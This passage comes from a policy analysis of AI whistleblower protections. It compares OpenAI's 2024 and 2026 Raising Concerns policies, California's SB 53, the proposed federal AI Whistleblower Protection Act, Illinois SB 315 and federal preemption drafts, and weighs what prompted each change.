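While the SEC stayed silent, OpenAI rewrote its exit papers and published a policy on reporting concerns. California passed a law that protects some AI whistleblowers, and senators introduced a bill that would protect them nationally. The complaints cannot have caused the earliest changes. They probably contributed to some of the later ones, but press coverage, other employees' public warnings and new legislation are often equally good or better explanations.

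### Changes that came before the complaint

OpenAI opened its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, according to the web page introducing its revised reporting policy (OpenAI, 2026), though Kwon had told the senators it opened in March. Either way, the line was running before Vox published the exit papers and before the whistleblowers went to the SEC, so the complaint did not prompt OpenAI to open it.

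The complaint also did not cause OpenAI to release former staff from their non-disparagement terms. OpenAI told them of the release on May 23, six days after Vox's first article, and had already given up most of the non-disparagement clauses by the time Kohn wrote to Gensler about them. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the release to media coverage. The complaint could have mattered only if OpenAI had known in May that it was coming, and there is no evidence of that.

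### How a confidential complaint could influence OpenAI

The complaint could have caused changes at OpenAI from June onward, but only once the company knew about the confidential filing. OpenAI could have heard about it from SEC staff, though nothing public shows that they contacted the company, or from The Washington Post's story of July 13. The complaint may well have had no effect on OpenAI in the first weeks after it was filed.

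Kwon told the senators that in July OpenAI had sent employees another message about non-disparagement and updated the relevant documents. The company has not published the message or its exact date. If OpenAI sent it before July 13, it was probably not reacting to news of the complaint, and if after July 22, it could equally have been reacting to the five senators. OpenAI had already made some changes by the time of The Post's first story, for which Wong said it had removed non-disparagement terms from the departure process.

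### The two versions of the Raising Concerns Policy

The best evidence of what changed after the complaint is a policy that OpenAI published and later revised. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), dated October 2024, is three pages long. The company replaced it on January 12, 2026 with the thirteen-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to outside authorities | OpenAI "does not prohibit" them | Staff are "always free" to make them |
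| Authorities named | The SEC, two labour agencies and any other agency that enforces laws | The same, plus Congress, the California attorney general's hotline and bodies authorized to receive reports |
| Telling OpenAI first | Not mentioned | Not required |
| Retaliation over an outside report | Covered only by a general ban | Expressly forbidden |
| Giving documents to an agency | Expressly allowed | Not mentioned |
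| People allowed to report outside | "Anyone" | Staff and others who work for OpenAI; former staff only in an appendix on the European Union |
| Safety concerns | Breaches of law or company policy | Any good-faith concern about a risk of harm |
| Whistleblower awards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The sentence about advance notice is the most useful addition because it addresses Kohn's allegation that employees needed OpenAI's consent. Someone who does not have to tell the company about a report does not need its permission to make one. KBR added a similar sentence to its confidentiality statement in 2015, so OpenAI's lawyers had a published model long before 2026.

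The revision is weaker than the 2024 policy in one respect. In 2024 OpenAI told staff that they could "provide documents or other information to" an agency. In 2026 it mentioned only reporting concerns, and it listed taking company documents outside its computer systems as theft "unless protected by law". An engineer who wants to send the SEC an empty test log must now work out whether the law protects her. The carve-outs that BlueLinx and Brink's accepted addressed this problem by mentioning documents.

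Employees worried about safety gained more from the revision. Under the 2024 policy, a safety concern counted as misconduct only if someone had broken a law or a company policy, and OpenAI referred complaints about product launches to the teams responsible for those launches. The 2026 policy covers gaps in testing, weak safeguards and new risks from more capable models. The Compliance team reviews these concerns and can pass them to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation and that some employees will remain dissatisfied.

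Both versions treat leaks as misconduct, and the 2026 version specifically mentions leaks to the media. Its European appendix allows public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example when an employee reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public.

The two policies address only some of Kohn's other allegations. Both let employees criticize OpenAI to the SEC, even if a non-disparagement clause would forbid it. Neither mentions the secrecy of the contracts themselves, although the 2024 permission to hand over documents would naturally include them. Neither policy mentions award waivers, so an employee could read both and still believe that she had signed away any payment for a tip.

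### A policy does not amend a contract

OpenAI can adopt or withdraw a policy on its own, but a signed contract normally stays as it is until both sides change it or the company gives up some of its rights. The policy could still help an employee in court. If OpenAI sued her for going to the SEC, she could argue that she had relied on its published promise, and a judge might hold the company to it, though few people would want to risk a lawsuit to find out.

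OpenAI still relies on its older contracts. When it published the revised policy, it wrote that revealing trade secrets "remains prohibited under confidentiality agreements for current and former employees", subject to the right to make protected disclosures. That exception would address much of the complaint if the agreements themselves contained it, but it is unclear whether they do, because the confidentiality agreement that new employees signed in 2024 has never become public.

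There is little evidence that OpenAI explained any of this to former employees. None of the May 2024 emails they quoted online mentioned a right to contact the SEC, and Kwon described the July message as one to employees. A former employee might find the policy on OpenAI's website, but apart from the EU appendix, it is written for current employees.

### Why OpenAI wrote the policy and revised it

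The October 2024 policy came three months after the complaint became news, and a repeated phrase is a small clue that the two are connected. When The Post asked about the complaint, Wong said that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures". OpenAI used the same phrase on its web page about the policy to explain what it was publishing. The phrase may be just the company's stock wording, but it at least suggests that OpenAI saw the policy as an answer to that kind of criticism.

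However, the main change that October may have been that OpenAI published its whistleblower policy. Wong had referred to an existing policy in July, and the handbook Kwon quoted on July 31 already let staff report to government agencies, in almost the same words as the published policy. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that passage was in the handbook before the complaint.

OpenAI also had other reasons to act in the autumn of 2024. Eight members of Congress had written to it, and current and former AI employees had publicly asked for a right to warn. The SEC had just charged eleven firms under Rule 21F-17, which would have prompted many corporate lawyers to reread their clients' policies. The effects of the complaint and the congressional pressure cannot be fully separated, because Grassley, Warren and Trahan had all relied on the July 1 letter. The complaint probably helped lead OpenAI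 to publish the policy, mainly by attracting attention.

The cause of the 2026 revision is easier to identify: it was probably California's SB 53, which had taken effect eleven days earlier. OpenAI names and links to the law, and tells staff that they can report violations of it through the attorney general's hotline. The new treatment of safety concerns also fits what the law requires.

SB 53 doesn't explain every addition, since it does not mention reports to Congress or specifically forbid companies from requiring advance notice. OpenAI's lawyers may have taken the sentence about advance notice from the SEC's orders and added Congress because its members had complained. They may also have just been thorough, working for a company that would begin the process of listing its shares a few months later. OpenAI has not given a reason for either addition.

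### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. In January 2026 LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one.

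The law protects employees differently depending on what they report. Any employee may report a violation of SB 53, because California already protected reports of illegal conduct. These violations include several safety failures that SB 53 made illegal. A large developer must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, avoid materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

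The law also protects a smaller group when they report dangers that break no law. These "covered employees" are people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the definitions reproduced by FindLaw. LawAI thinks this probably includes most staff whose work relates to safety, but a court could limit it to a few members of one team. An engineer who reports a danger outside her area of responsibility may have no protection.

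The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A huge cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out does not fit the definition. LawAI objects that nobody can calculate such numbers in advance for a new technology, and that New York's whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person.

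Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or name members of Congress, though a court might count members of Congress as a federal authority. A covered employee can warn the attorney general about a lawful danger without losing her job, but he may be unable to act because he has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken the law.

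The part of SB 53 closest to the whistleblowers' complaint is its rule on contracts. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. As under Rule 21F-17, a contract can violate the law even if the company punishes nobody. Because the ban includes enforcement, it also covers agreements signed before 2026. But the law protects an "employee" and does not mention former employees, so it is uncertain how much it helps a former OpenAI researcher with an old exit release.

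SB 53 would probably still allow contracts that make employees waive whistleblower awards. The law forbids contracts that "prevent" disclosure, and an employee who has waived an award can still disclose everything she knows. SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no award of its own.

Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either through a permanent notice in the workplace or in writing once a year. Kohn had asked the SEC for a similar notice, though he wanted former staff to get one too. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. In its general policy, OpenAI promises an update within 30 days to people who report misconduct, but tells those with safety concerns only that Compliance will follow up and let them know when the review is over. OpenAI may do more for covered employees than it promises in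 that policy.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask for an early injunction, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The state's own penalty is a much weaker deterrent, at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaches of SB 53's other requirements.

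Noor, the invented engineer whose company skipped a bioweapons test, would be in a better position under SB 53 if Larkfield AI were a large frontier developer. If Larkfield had promised the test in its published framework, skipping it would violate the law, and she could report the violation to her manager or the state regardless of her job. Without that promise, she would need to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger on a catastrophic scale. What Larkfield had told investors wouldn't matter in either case.

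The SEC complaint has little visible connection with SB 53. California legislators had already put whistleblower protections into SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that was introduced in February 2024 and that the governor vetoed that September. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists three advocacy groups as the sponsors of SB 53 and Anthropic among its supporters. It also notes that legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower section. The complaint may have made the ban on restrictive contracts easier to argue for, but AI employees' public warnings are a much more plausible influence on the rest of the law.

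### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Schatz, who had led the five senators' letter to OpenAI. The bill would cover far more people than SB 53 does. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at almost any business, not just at developers of the largest models.

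They could report any violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. The bill separately covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. A reasonable belief would be enough in each case, and the person could go to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or a manager.

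Under the bill, someone who faced retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to a jury in federal court. She could get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill's complaint procedure comes from an aviation safety law with a 90-day filing deadline, so the years the bill allows for going to court may help less than they appear to.

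The bill also provides that no contract or company policy may waive these rights, and that an employer may not require arbitration first. Vox published an OpenAI exit release in which departing staff gave up past legal claims, including "whistleblowing". A release like that could not waive a claim under the bill.

Kohn objected to contracts that stop people from reporting in the first place, while the bill mainly deals with what an employer does after a report. If OpenAI took back a former employee's equity because she had gone to a regulator, that would probably be illegal retaliation, since the bill covers "post-employment" terms. But if a clause in her contract scared her out of reporting, there would be no retaliation. Unlike Rule 21F-17, the bill has no general ban on impeding reports, and it offers whistleblowers no award. AIWI found other gaps in the bill's coverage, including contractors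 who test developers' models and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

The table compares the bill and SB 53 on points where federal securities law leaves AI employees exposed.

| Gap in securities law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that break no law | Covered if substantial and specific | Covered only for some employees and catastrophic risks |
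| Reports to a manager at a private company | Protected | Protected |
| Reports to Congress | Protected | Unclear |
| Reports to journalists | Not protected | Not protected |
| Independent contractors who face retaliation | Protected | Not protected |
| Contracts that forbid safety reports | Cannot waive the bill's protections, but not banned outright | Banned for covered employees |
| Awards for safety reports | None | None |

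Grassley's bill has the best-documented link to the whistleblowers. His office's press release, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cites his 2024 letter to Altman as background to the bill, and that letter drew heavily on Kohn's. His office later justified the bill by referring to the "chilling effect" of AI companies' alleged nondisclosure agreements, a phrase Kohn had already used.

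There are still good reasons not to give the complaint all the credit. Grassley had championed whistleblowers for decades, and Congress has often written protections for one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* cites a 1978 law on nuclear energy as an early example. Supporters of the bill also point to the June 2024 open letter. Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces Urgently Needed AI Whistleblower Bill* mentions it alongside the SEC complaint, and the 22 groups that endorsed the bill wrote about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", which was the open letter's subject, not Kohn's. The complaint probably helps explain why Grassley took up AI companies when he did, but the open letter better explains which disclosures he chose to protect.

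### The bill's prospects and other new laws

The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee and seems to have stayed there. On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) notes that the amendment "was ordered to lie on the table", which means only that the Senate could take it up later, not that the Senate rejected it. Senators submitted hundreds of other amendments to the same bill.

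By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Neither Grassley's bill nor his amendment appears to have received a vote by early December. The protections could still pass if negotiators add them to the final defence bill. Otherwise they lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and a member would have to reintroduce them in the next one.

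Neither the Senate nor the groups pressing for AI regulation treated whistleblowers as their main concern that autumn. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and their allies wrote to Senate leaders in September to demand binding safety standards and independent audits. They mentioned whistleblower protections only among other measures that deserved attention. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

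The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, a law modelled largely on California's SB 53, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its whistleblower provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, a year before its audit requirements (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). Like California, Illinois requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights and give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

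Congress could weaken both state laws. In June 2026, Rep. Lori Trahan, who had questioned Altman about the SEC complaint two years earlier, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says it would make the leading state rules on transparency, audits and retaliation national. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes narrower protection for whistleblowers. The draft covers reports that a company has violated federal AI laws, but it lacks the notices and anonymous channels that the states require.

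The House draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill that would also override state AI laws. Under the House draft, California could argue that its whistleblower rules should survive because they regulate employment, not model development. If a court disagreed, a safety engineer at OpenAI could lose her right to report a lawful but catastrophic danger without gaining an equivalent federal right.
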